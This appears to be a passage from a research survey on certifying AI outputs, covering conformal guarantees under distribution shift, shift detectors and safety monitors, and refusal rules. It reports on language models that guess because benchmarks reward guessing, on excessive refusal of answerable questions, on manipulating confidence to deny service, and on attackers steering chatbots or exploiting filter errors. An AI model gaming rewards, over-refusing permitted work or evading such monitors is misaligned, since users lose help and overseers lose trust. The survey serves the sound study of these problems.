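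An answer can be correct but unprovable when the problem has more than one solution, as when the two treatments are equally fast. Any division of the dose is then correct, but proving this requires proving that two programs will always agree, and for some pairs of programs no such proof exists. A system that answers only when it has a proof would have to refuse in those cases, even though it has a correct answer.

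These results support letting a system answer "I don't know", because it can then avoid errors altogether. A system that always answers will sometimes be wrong, and no checker can reliably identify all its errors. A system that may give up needs the time limit because no program can always determine in advance which descriptions have only one solution.

The errors may matter less than they appear to, however. If the two treatments differ only after a thousand decimal places, the patient loses almost no time by getting the slower one. This choice counts as an error because the theorems measure the distance from the correct durations, which change completely when the other treatment becomes faster. Bastounis and colleagues extend their conclusions to any artificial general intelligence by arguing that it would have to pass the Turing test, and therefore attempt every description. That premise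 is separate from the theorems, which do not imply that a system must make mistakes on ordinary paraphrases like the question about Lisa and John.

### How often these limits matter

The theorem in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concerns proving both that a behaviour complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds some large number. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of the behaviour. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough, which overstates the theorem. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim about complexity is unprovable by itself, so compliance alone may still be provable. For example, if the policy is that a hotel booking must cost at most 2,000 euros, a checker can certify every compliant booking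 by comparing two numbers, however complex the rest of the record is.

Many proof-gated systems, such as the tax system of Avni and colleagues, check only rules that a program can always evaluate, so undecidability does not affect them. Even a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs does not have to approve every safe one. Pérez-Acle proves that such a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must approve and no forbidden ones. For example, a developer could require agents to write programs in a restricted form whose safety can always be checked, though the gatekeeper would then refuse safe programs written in other ways.

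Hard cases also appear to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language, and sound methods settled the safety of 98.2% of them. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, some of them longer, every violation found came within the first 123 steps. However, random instructions are a poor model of real software, and a program can be hard to check without referring to its checker. For example, a short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden operation if it found one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify its safety without proving the conjecture.

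*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.98 out of 1 at recognising programs that halt, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When it correctly judged that a program could run forever, it had to describe an endless path through the program as a certificate, and only 41% of these certificates were valid. The rejected ones were in the right format but described the path wrongly. Better provers could probably produce valid certificates for many of these programs, since the failures came from mistakes and not from undecidability.

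None of these theorems involves a distribution of inputs. The same hard instances exist before and after a shift, but they may appear more often afterwards, for example if an attacker starts writing programs against the system. If the certification rate falls sharply, the operator should therefore look first for a practical cause, such as a prover that has not learned to handle the new inputs. But for a task as general as judging arbitrary programs, no amount of training can eliminate every refusal, so the designer has to plan for missing certificates even with an excellent prover.

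## Certificates whose assumptions no longer hold

An operator can notice missing certificates because the certification rate falls. But if a premise behind the certificates becomes false, the checker keeps accepting them, and the rate may not change. One example is the stopping calculation that assumed dry asphalt when the road was icy. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, and it can compute some of those premises from the input, but it must accept the rest unverified.

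How much it takes on trust depends on the kind of certificate:

| Certificate | Premises about the world | What a shift can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the input itself, such as a greatest common divisor | None, as long as the specification is the right one | Certificates go missing, but accepted ones remain true |
| Safety proof about a model of a physical system, such as a stopping distance | The model fits the real system | Accepted certificates become false if the system leaves the range the model covers |
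| Statistical guarantee about a population, such as "at most 10% errors" | New cases come from the same population as the test cases | The error rate exceeds the guarantee, even if every new case is of a familiar kind |

A safety proof can allow for some change in conditions. If it covers every friction coefficient above 0.5, it still holds when a car goes from dry asphalt to a slightly damp road. A statistical guarantee is more fragile, because a change in the proportions of familiar cases is enough to invalidate it.

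### Conformal prediction

The best-known method for producing statistical guarantees is *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. It turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. The model need not be accurate, though a poor one will produce wide ranges. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a common version that needs little computation. Suppose engineers want to predict a car's stopping distance, with ranges that are right 90% of the time:

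1. They train a model on one set of test stops and then leave it unchanged.
2. They use it to predict 99 other stops and record the size of each error.
3. They sort the errors and pick the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 metres.
4. For each new stop, they report the prediction plus or minus 3 metres. If the model predicts 29 metres, the range is 26 to 32.

The new stop's error and the 99 recorded ones make 100. If nothing distinguishes the new stop from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, the true distance lies within the range. This argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

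A checker that verified every step of this calculation would still accept the range of 26 to 32 metres on ice, where the car needs about 204 metres to stop. The range would not widen on ice, so its width would give no warning, because it depends only on the old stops.

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all inputs, so the ranges may be wrong much more often on some kinds of input than on others. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% at almost every individual input, for every possible distribution, would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

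Later research has extended the method to other kinds of error. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses it to limit the error rate among the inputs that a classifier answers when it can abstain. The new guarantees still require exchangeable or independent data.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a system gets 5% of easy cases and 50% of hard cases wrong. If 10% of the cases are hard, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and the operator can truthfully promise at most 10% errors. If the share of hard cases rises to 60%, the error rate becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%, even though the system is no worse at either kind of case.

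If the operator knows how the mix has changed, they can correct the estimate by weighting each calibration case. The weight is the frequency of such inputs in use divided by their frequency in the calibration data. An easy case has a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a hard case has a weight of 0.6/0.1, or 6. Among 1,000 calibration cases, the 45 errors on easy cases then count as 20, and the 50 errors on hard cases count as 300. The total is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%, which is the correct error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, illustrates the method with two similar groups.

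Weighted conformal prediction applies the same weights when it picks the cut-off in the sorted list of errors, and also gives the new case a weight. If large errors are more common in the new mix, the cut-off moves up and the ranges widen until they again contain the right answer 90% of the time. The cut-off is less precise, however, because it now depends mostly on the 100 hard cases. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case, which gives about 265 in this example instead of 1,000.

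Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal ranges with a 90% target contained the right answer 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers skewed the mix of test inputs. Using the true weights raised the figure under the shift to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from the new inputs, without their correct answers, raised it to 91.0%.

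Weighting works only if the rule linking inputs to answers has stayed the same and the new inputs could have occurred in the calibration data. If the engineers never tested the car on ice, they have no icy stops to give more weight to. If they did test it on ice but the model's inputs include nothing about friction, weights based on those inputs cannot distinguish icy stops from dry ones.

### A guarantee for any prompt

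Some guarantees look statistical but need no assumption about the inputs. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents VALID, a method for companies that want a chatbot to stay on one subject even when a user tries to steer it off topic. A medical chatbot, for example, should not explain how to commit tax fraud. VALID limits the probability of any given off-topic response, whatever the user types.

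VALID combines a large general model with a small *guide model* that the developers train only on text from the permitted subject. The large model reads the prompt x and proposes a response y. Let L(y|x) be the probability that it proposes y, and let G(y) be the probability that the guide assigns to the same text without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts the response only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

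where N is the length of the response and k sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, the large model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

In any one attempt, the system outputs y with probability at most L(y|x), and only if y passes the test. The probability is therefore at most 2^(kN) × G(y) per attempt, and at most T times that overall. The prompt does not appear in this bound, so no change in what users ask can falsify the guarantee. A clever prompt can make the large model more likely to propose a forbidden response, but this also makes the response more likely to fail the test.

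In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They could limit the probability of every off-topic response in their test set to 1 in 100,000 while rejecting 15% of the on-topic ones. On a medical benchmark, the large model scored 73.4% alone, 66.7% with a limit of 1 in 100,000, and 47.7% with a limit of 1 in 10 billion. VALID therefore rejected about 9% of the model's correct answers at the looser limit and 35% at the stricter one.

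The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will stay on topic. There may be a vast number of forbidden responses. If a million different texts explain the same fraud, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on each gives no useful limit on the probability that the chatbot will produce one of them. Nobody can list all forbidden responses, so the limits were computed for a finite sample.

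The certificate also does not show that an answer is true or fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The guide does not receive the prompt, so VALID might also accept this answer when someone asks how often to shower. They add that a small guide often can't distinguish a statement from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

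If the permitted subject shifted, VALID would probably refuse more correct answers. For example, if doctors began asking about a new disease, the guide would give low probabilities to correct answers that used unfamiliar terms. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies poor generalisation as the main weakness of a guide trained on only a limited amount of text on one subject. Its method, PRISM, trains a small, general-purpose pretrained language model to score on-topic responses high and off-topic ones low. The paper reports that two versions of PRISM reject off-topic responses better than VALID and give tighter limits. The bound still holds, since its proof requires only that the guide's score not depend on the prompt. But PRISM learns from examples of off-topic text, so its limits may be looser for off-topic text unlike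 those examples.

### Detecting a shift

When a guarantee does depend on the inputs, an operator can monitor them and suspend the guarantee if they change. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. This is difficult because the detector has to learn only from familiar inputs, without knowing what unfamiliar ones will be like.

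Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no rule can classify them all correctly, since the same input could come from either source. They prove that detection can also fail when the two never overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this negative result. Any finite set of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar, and more data may not settle which is right.

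Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, such as a gap of known minimum size between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This may explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks, where unfamiliar images often look very different from familiar ones. But an operator rarely knows whether the next shift will leave such a gap.

Many practical out-of-distribution detectors rely on a classifier's internal features or its confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own categories. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on its features ranked a random dog as stranger than a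 random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A classifier can also have low confidence on an ambiguous but familiar image and high confidence in a wrong label for an unfamiliar one.

Many shifts do no harm, so even a perfect shift detector would raise unnecessary alarms. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect only shifts that may make a model less accurate. They train new classifiers to agree with the existing one on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If the training data largely determine the right answers for the new inputs, the new classifiers will rarely disagree with the existing one. If they disagree often, the training data don't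 determine those answers, and the existing classifier may be wrong.

False alarms remain difficult to rule out. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that earlier monitors of this type had no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts, and proposes one that provably detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the disagreement method to models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 14 datasets, its monitor matched or beat 15 existing methods on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on harmless ones.

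The theory behind this monitor covers less than the experiments. Its guarantee limits false alarms only when the inputs have not shifted, so it does not cover harmless shifts. The researchers also prove that the monitor's signal separates shifted inputs from familiar ones on average if the shift is severe enough. They estimated this condition on ten benchmarks, and it did not hold on any of them. The mechanism that the proof relies on did appear on nine of the ten, which is some reason to expect the signal to work on milder shifts.

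Monitors that check only a model's inputs and answers cannot detect some harmful shifts. If a tax rate rises but incomes stay the same, a tax model's inputs and answers don't change, so the monitor's result doesn't either. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers, an operator can identify only shifts in the inputs.

### Monitoring safety directly

An alternative is to monitor the model's error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when a model's average error rises too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

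A physical system can often measure whether it is close to danger, which makes direct monitoring easier. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the advantage of direct monitoring with a simulated cart that balances a pole, varying gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, but its controller still kept the pole upright. An alarm for unfamiliar movements would have stopped a system that was working safely. Lee and Lin's poster on this research, *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, concludes that monitoring safety properties directly is less conservative than detecting shift.

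The monitor that Lin and colleagues built predicts a car's next five positions and calculates how close it will come to an obstacle. It subtracts a margin for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result falls below the minimum safe distance. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets the margin. After each prediction, the monitor compares the forecast with what happened, and updates the error rate it aims for:

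δ(next) = δ(now) + γ(δ − e),

where δ is the long-run target, γ is a small step size, and e is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the rate that the monitor aims for, which increases the margin.

This method doesn't need exchangeability, because it corrects itself wherever the data come from, but it guarantees only the long-run average. With the paper's target of 10% and step size of 0.005, the share of misses over T predictions is at most 10% plus 21/T. That allows 20.5% over 200 predictions and 11% over 2,100. The misses could also cluster at the sharpest corner.

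In one test, Lin and colleagues removed five of the 21 laser distance readings that a simulated car used to steer. With the adaptive margin alone, the monitor predicted 56% of the safety violations. After they retrained its prediction model on cases the model had got badly wrong, the monitor predicted 94%, but the share of alarms that were justified fell from 92% to 76%. The 56% result is a better guide to how the monitor might perform when it first meets a new condition. The main tests compared versions of the monitor with one another, not with shift detectors, so the evidence that it is less conservative than those detectors comes mostly from the cart and pole.

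Direct monitoring also relies on assumptions. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. If a sensor misplaces a wall, the monitor may calculate that the car is a safe distance away because it is using the wrong position for the wall.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more ambitious proposal, that powerful AI systems should come with proofs of safety. The dispute over this proposal is mainly about whether anyone can make the premises of such proofs reliable enough. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the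 world model includes uncertainty, the certificate may limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it. Supporters argue that the stakes are too high to rely on testing, which cannot cover every situation a system will meet.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof establishes facts about symbols, not about the physical world. Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are far too complex to model with the necessary precision. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the current state of the world accurately enough to use it.

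Dalrymple and colleagues already make their guarantees relative to a world model, so the two sides mainly disagree about how good the model can be. One reply is that the model need not predict events exactly, as long as it allows for the truth as one possibility. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of an action under cautious but plausible hypotheses about the world, instead of only the most likely one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests building an AI system that maintains many competing theories and using it to block dangerous actions by other systems. Considering several theories would help if one is wrong and another is right, but not if all of them leave out the same danger.

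The objection is weaker for software. The software travel agent needs models only of its tools, and a developer can often restrict a tool, unlike the human body or the weather, so that it behaves as its model says, for example by capping each payment.

For physical systems, a more cautious model makes false certificates rarer but valid ones harder to obtain. Suppose the car's certificate always assumed ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1. With 35 metres of clear road, the car could then certify a stop only at speeds up to about 8.3 metres per second (30 kilometres per hour), even on a dry summer day. At 20 metres per second it could usually stop in time but could not certify this, so it would need a fallback. A certificate issued at 8.3 metres per second would still be false if the coefficient were as low as 0.05, because the car would then take 70 metres to stop.

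## Refusing when confidence is low

A system that is unsure of an answer can withhold it. Researchers have studied this approach since the 1950s, mostly for systems that supply no certificates and use a confidence score to decide whether to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper on character recognition by C. K. Chow.

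A *selective classifier* combines a predictor h with a rule for when to answer. The rule usually compares a confidence score g(x) with a threshold τ. The system answers h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and refuses otherwise. Two numbers describe its performance:

- Coverage = Pr[g(x) ≥ τ], the share of inputs that it answers.
- Selective risk = Pr[h(x) ≠ F*(x) | g(x) ≥ τ], the share of its answers that are wrong.

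A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of those wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, also lowers selective risk.

### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on the losses from errors and refusals. Suppose a wrong answer has loss C, a refusal has loss R and a right answer has no loss. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, the expected loss is pC from giving it and R from withholding it. The system should therefore refuse when p > R/C. This is *Chow's rule*, established in 1970.

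Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 euros and a refusal costs 20 euros, because somebody then has to handle the case. The system should therefore refuse whenever the probability of an error exceeds 20%. Now suppose 1,000 inputs fall into five groups of 200, with error probabilities of 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The table shows the results as the system answers more groups, starting with the safest.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
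|---|---|---|---|
| 1% only | 20% | 1% | €16,200 |
| 1% and 4% | 40% | 2.5% | €13,000 |
| 1% to 10% | 60% | 5% | €11,000 |
| 1% to 25% | 80% | 10% | €12,000 |
| All | 100% | 20% | €20,000 |

Answering three groups costs the least, as Chow's rule implies. Answering the fourth group as well would add 50 errors, which cost 5,000 euros, and save only 4,000 euros in refusals. The selective risk would still be only 10%, but the rule's 20% limit applies to each answer, not to the average.

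### Low confidence and missing certificates

A proof-gated system that refuses uncertified answers also has a coverage, which is its certification rate β, and a selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. If the checker's soundness error is s, accepted wrong answers make up at most a share s of all inputs on average, so the selective risk is at most s/β. If s is zero, the selective risk is zero on any distribution. If s is 1%, the selective risk is at most 1.25% when β is 80%, and at most 5% when β is 20%. A shift that lowers β can therefore raise the selective risk even if the checker is as sound as before.

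Refusal based on confidence works even for questions that no formal specification covers, but the confidence score is only an estimate and can be high for a wrong answer. After a shift, a confidence threshold may let many more wrong answers through while the system still answers the same share of questions. A sound proof gate instead mainly rejects more correct answers, because the prover cannot certify them.

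Chow's rule also helps decide whether to accept an uncertified answer. The probability of error is one minus the uncertified accuracy. For the arithmetic models of Amit and colleagues, this was about 3% after plain transcript learning and 35% after annotated transcript learning. If a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the operator should accept uncertified answers from the plain model and refuse those from the annotated one. Refusing them from the plain model makes sense only if an error is more than about 33 times as bad as a refusal. The operator would need new figures after a shift.

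### The selective classification gap

A good refusal rule ranks inputs by how likely the system is to answer them correctly and refuses the lowest-ranked ones. *Know When to Abstain* uses a likelihood-ratio test, in which the system answers if the input is sufficiently more typical of the cases it gets right than of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order.

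Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real system falls short of a perfect ranking, which would place every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier's overall accuracy is a, perfect ranking would make its answers 100% accurate up to a coverage of a. At a higher coverage c, some answers must be wrong, and the accuracy would be a/c. The *selective classification gap* at a given coverage is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the table above, overall accuracy is 80%, so perfect ranking would let the system answer 800 inputs without an error. The actual system makes 80 errors at that coverage, which is a gap of 10 percentage points. At full coverage the gap is always zero, because the system answers every input however they are ranked.

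Rabanser and Papernot give an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

- Noise: some inputs do not determine the right answer, so even the best possible classifier would make errors.
- Approximation error: the classifier makes more errors than the best possible one.
- Ranking error: the system answers the wrong inputs. This term is the average chance of being right on the best selection of inputs, minus the average chance on the actual selection.
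- Sampling error: a gap measured on n test cases is uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√n.
- Other errors, mainly from imperfect training and distribution shift.

The terms are best read as a list of possible causes, because they overlap and their sum can be much larger than the gap. The paper's formula for approximation error is also flawed. With two classes, 0 and 1, it gives zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is almost certainly wrong, so the gap can exceed the stated limit. The limit holds if the term measures what was intended, the classifier's extra errors.

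The experiments support the list. On *two moons*, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, the gap grew when the researchers added noise or used a simpler classifier. They also tested Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on a general-knowledge exam. Its average gap over all coverage levels was 0.018 on the quarter of questions where people and language models agreed most, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least.

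### Why temperature scaling does not close the gap

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The most widely used way to calibrate a trained classifier is *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw score z of every class by the same number T before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

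A T above 1 makes the classifier less confident about everything. Suppose it gave 1,000 answers with 99% confidence, and 200 of them were wrong. Scaling might reduce the confidence in all 1,000 to an accurate 80%. The operator would then know that one in five was wrong, but would be no better at telling which ones.

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how answers rank by confidence. With three or more, it can. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input has class scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the classifier's confidence is 57.6% for the first input and 51.2% for the second. At T = 3, the order reverses, with 41.1% for the first and 42.8% for the second. They argue that such reversals require finely tuned scores, but in this example the reversal persists at every higher temperature. Their experiments are more convincing than this argument.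 On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on the tests with Gemma, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap roughly unchanged. Combining five separately trained versions of a model reduced the gap because it changed the ranking.

Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with the ratio of the penalties for refusing and for answering wrongly. The ranking of answers by confidence determines which combinations of coverage and risk the system can achieve, and accurate probabilities help the operator choose among them.

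### Confidence after a shift

Rabanser and Papernot tested shift in three settings. They sheared, rotated and moved the two moons after training. They used CIFAR-10C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap widened as the shift became more severe, and they concluded that refusal no longer isolated the easy inputs.

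The gap also widens when a system makes more errors, so a wider gap does not by itself mean that confidence has become less informative. A system that refused at random would have a gap of 10 points at half coverage if its accuracy were 90%, and 40 points if its accuracy were 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that analyse satellite images. On clean images, refusing the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As the researchers corrupted the images more severely, this benefit fell to zero, the same as for random refusal. For the most overconfident models, refusing these predictions made the remaining ones less accurate.

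How well refusal works depends on the amount of shift. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested language models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, the models made errors in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence. On moderately different text, refusal could still cut the share of sentences with errors from 58.8% to roughly 15–25%, but only if the models answered few sentences. On the least familiar text, the models made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no confidence score could identify a useful set of correct ones. Even a perfect ranking would have left only about 5% of the sentences to answer.

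A study of video questions is harder to interpret. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips and had it report its confidence in each answer. The median confidence was 0.9 whether the model received up to 18 frames from each clip or only 6. Ortiz concludes that the model failed to detect when it lacked evidence, and argues that confidence should never exceed what the evidence can support.

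The refusal rule still worked well with fewer frames. When the model answered everything, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%. At a confidence threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but selective risk hardly changed (9.4% to 9.3%). Average confidence fell by 2.8 percentage points and accuracy by 3.8, so confidence tracked accuracy fairly closely, even though it did not track the number of frames. The 0.71 threshold would also have blocked the wrong answer in Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, a question about two dogs that the model answered with a confidence of 0.70.

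Ortiz's other measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, better supports the conclusion. When the model saw only the first half of each clip, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but this probability fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. A threshold on this measure would have reacted much less to the missing evidence.

An operator can also compare new inputs with the training data instead of relying on the model's confidence alone. Some methods that do this, such as PQ learning, come with guarantees.

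### Refusal by language models

A language model can refuse in words, by saying that it doesn't know or that a question lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Other questions rest on false premises, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. The tests also include answerable questions, to detect models that refuse too often.

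Larger models were hardly better at refusing, and training models to reason step by step made them worse. Two such models refused 24% less often, on average, than the versions without this training. This happened even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. The models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a response was a refusal, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

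The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has continued. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at refusing than the models they came from, and that rewarding more efficient reasoning helped. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six leading vision-language models 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. The models declined 2.6% of the time when an instruction could refer to more than one object, and 41.3% of the time when the object was absent. Within the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to fewer refusals.

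Models' internal states contain some of the information needed to decide when to refuse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use internal states to predict errors on problems that do have answers. While the model works, a small added network estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. If this falls below the value of refusing, the model stops. This applies Chow's rule at every step and saves the computation needed to finish a wrong answer.

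The language model Phi-3 solved only 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When it refused 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for earlier methods. At the same refusal rate, another model, Qwen2.5, went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Both models would have reached 100% if the confidence estimate had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. A proof-gated system could use a similar estimate to decide when to stop searching for a certificate.

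### Rewards for guessing and the cost of refusal

Language models may guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and wrong answers and refusals earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it refuses when unsure and about 76 if it guesses, but guessing also adds about 24 wrong answers.

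Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with error probability p then has an expected score of

(1 − p) − p × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is below 1 − t. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. With a target of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper mistakenly prints two), and the model that guesses scores about 4 instead of 76. The model that refuses still scores 70.

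AbstentionBench partly supports this explanation. In one series of models released at successive stages of training, the models became worse at refusing when they should after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for saying "I don't know" to this kind of training. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

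Too much refusal also harms users. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructing two versions of GPT-4o to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated unsupported answers in a 50-question test, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased appropriate refusals without causing many more inappropriate ones.

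How often a system should refuse depends on how it is used. If a wrong tax answer leads to a fine and an accountant is available, frequent refusal may be sensible. If the user has nowhere else to turn, a refusal does more harm and the system should accept more risk of error. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the harm in every application, so they want the instructions to include a target, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

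Refusals can also fall unevenly on different groups of people. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) demonstrates that someone can manipulate a model's confidence to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. The proposed defence combines calibration audits, which can detect confidence that is artificially low relative to the model's accuracy, with cryptographic proofs about the model's computations. An operator could abuse a proof gate in a similar way by giving the prover too little time on cases the operator wants to refuse. A calibration audit would not detect this, so an auditor would have to compare the time allowed and the certification rate across groups.

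## What refusal can guarantee under arbitrary shift

Some methods of refusal limit errors even if the new inputs look nothing like the training data or an attacker has chosen them. These methods need a sample of the new inputs, and they may refuse most of them. A confidence threshold offers no guarantee after a shift, because the confidence scores may be misleading on the new inputs.

### Why a system that always answers cannot be safe

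A learner that must answer every input cannot guarantee few errors when the inputs are arbitrary. One reason, given by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Perturbations*, is that the training data may not determine the right answers. Lung scans from before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, so two rules that fit those scans equally well can disagree about scans that show it.

The other reason is that a single error may be all an attacker needs. If a spammer finds one explicit image that a filter lets through, they can send a million near copies of it, and the filter will then be wrong about almost everything it receives. This can also happen without an attacker, if many new inputs resemble one that the system gets wrong.

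A learner that can refuse inputs can still fail if it fixes its refusal rule during training. The spammer only has to find one image that the filter accepts and gets wrong, then send many copies of it. Each copy may look normal, and only the number of copies is suspicious. The learner therefore has to see the new inputs before it decides which to refuse, but it doesn't need their correct answers.

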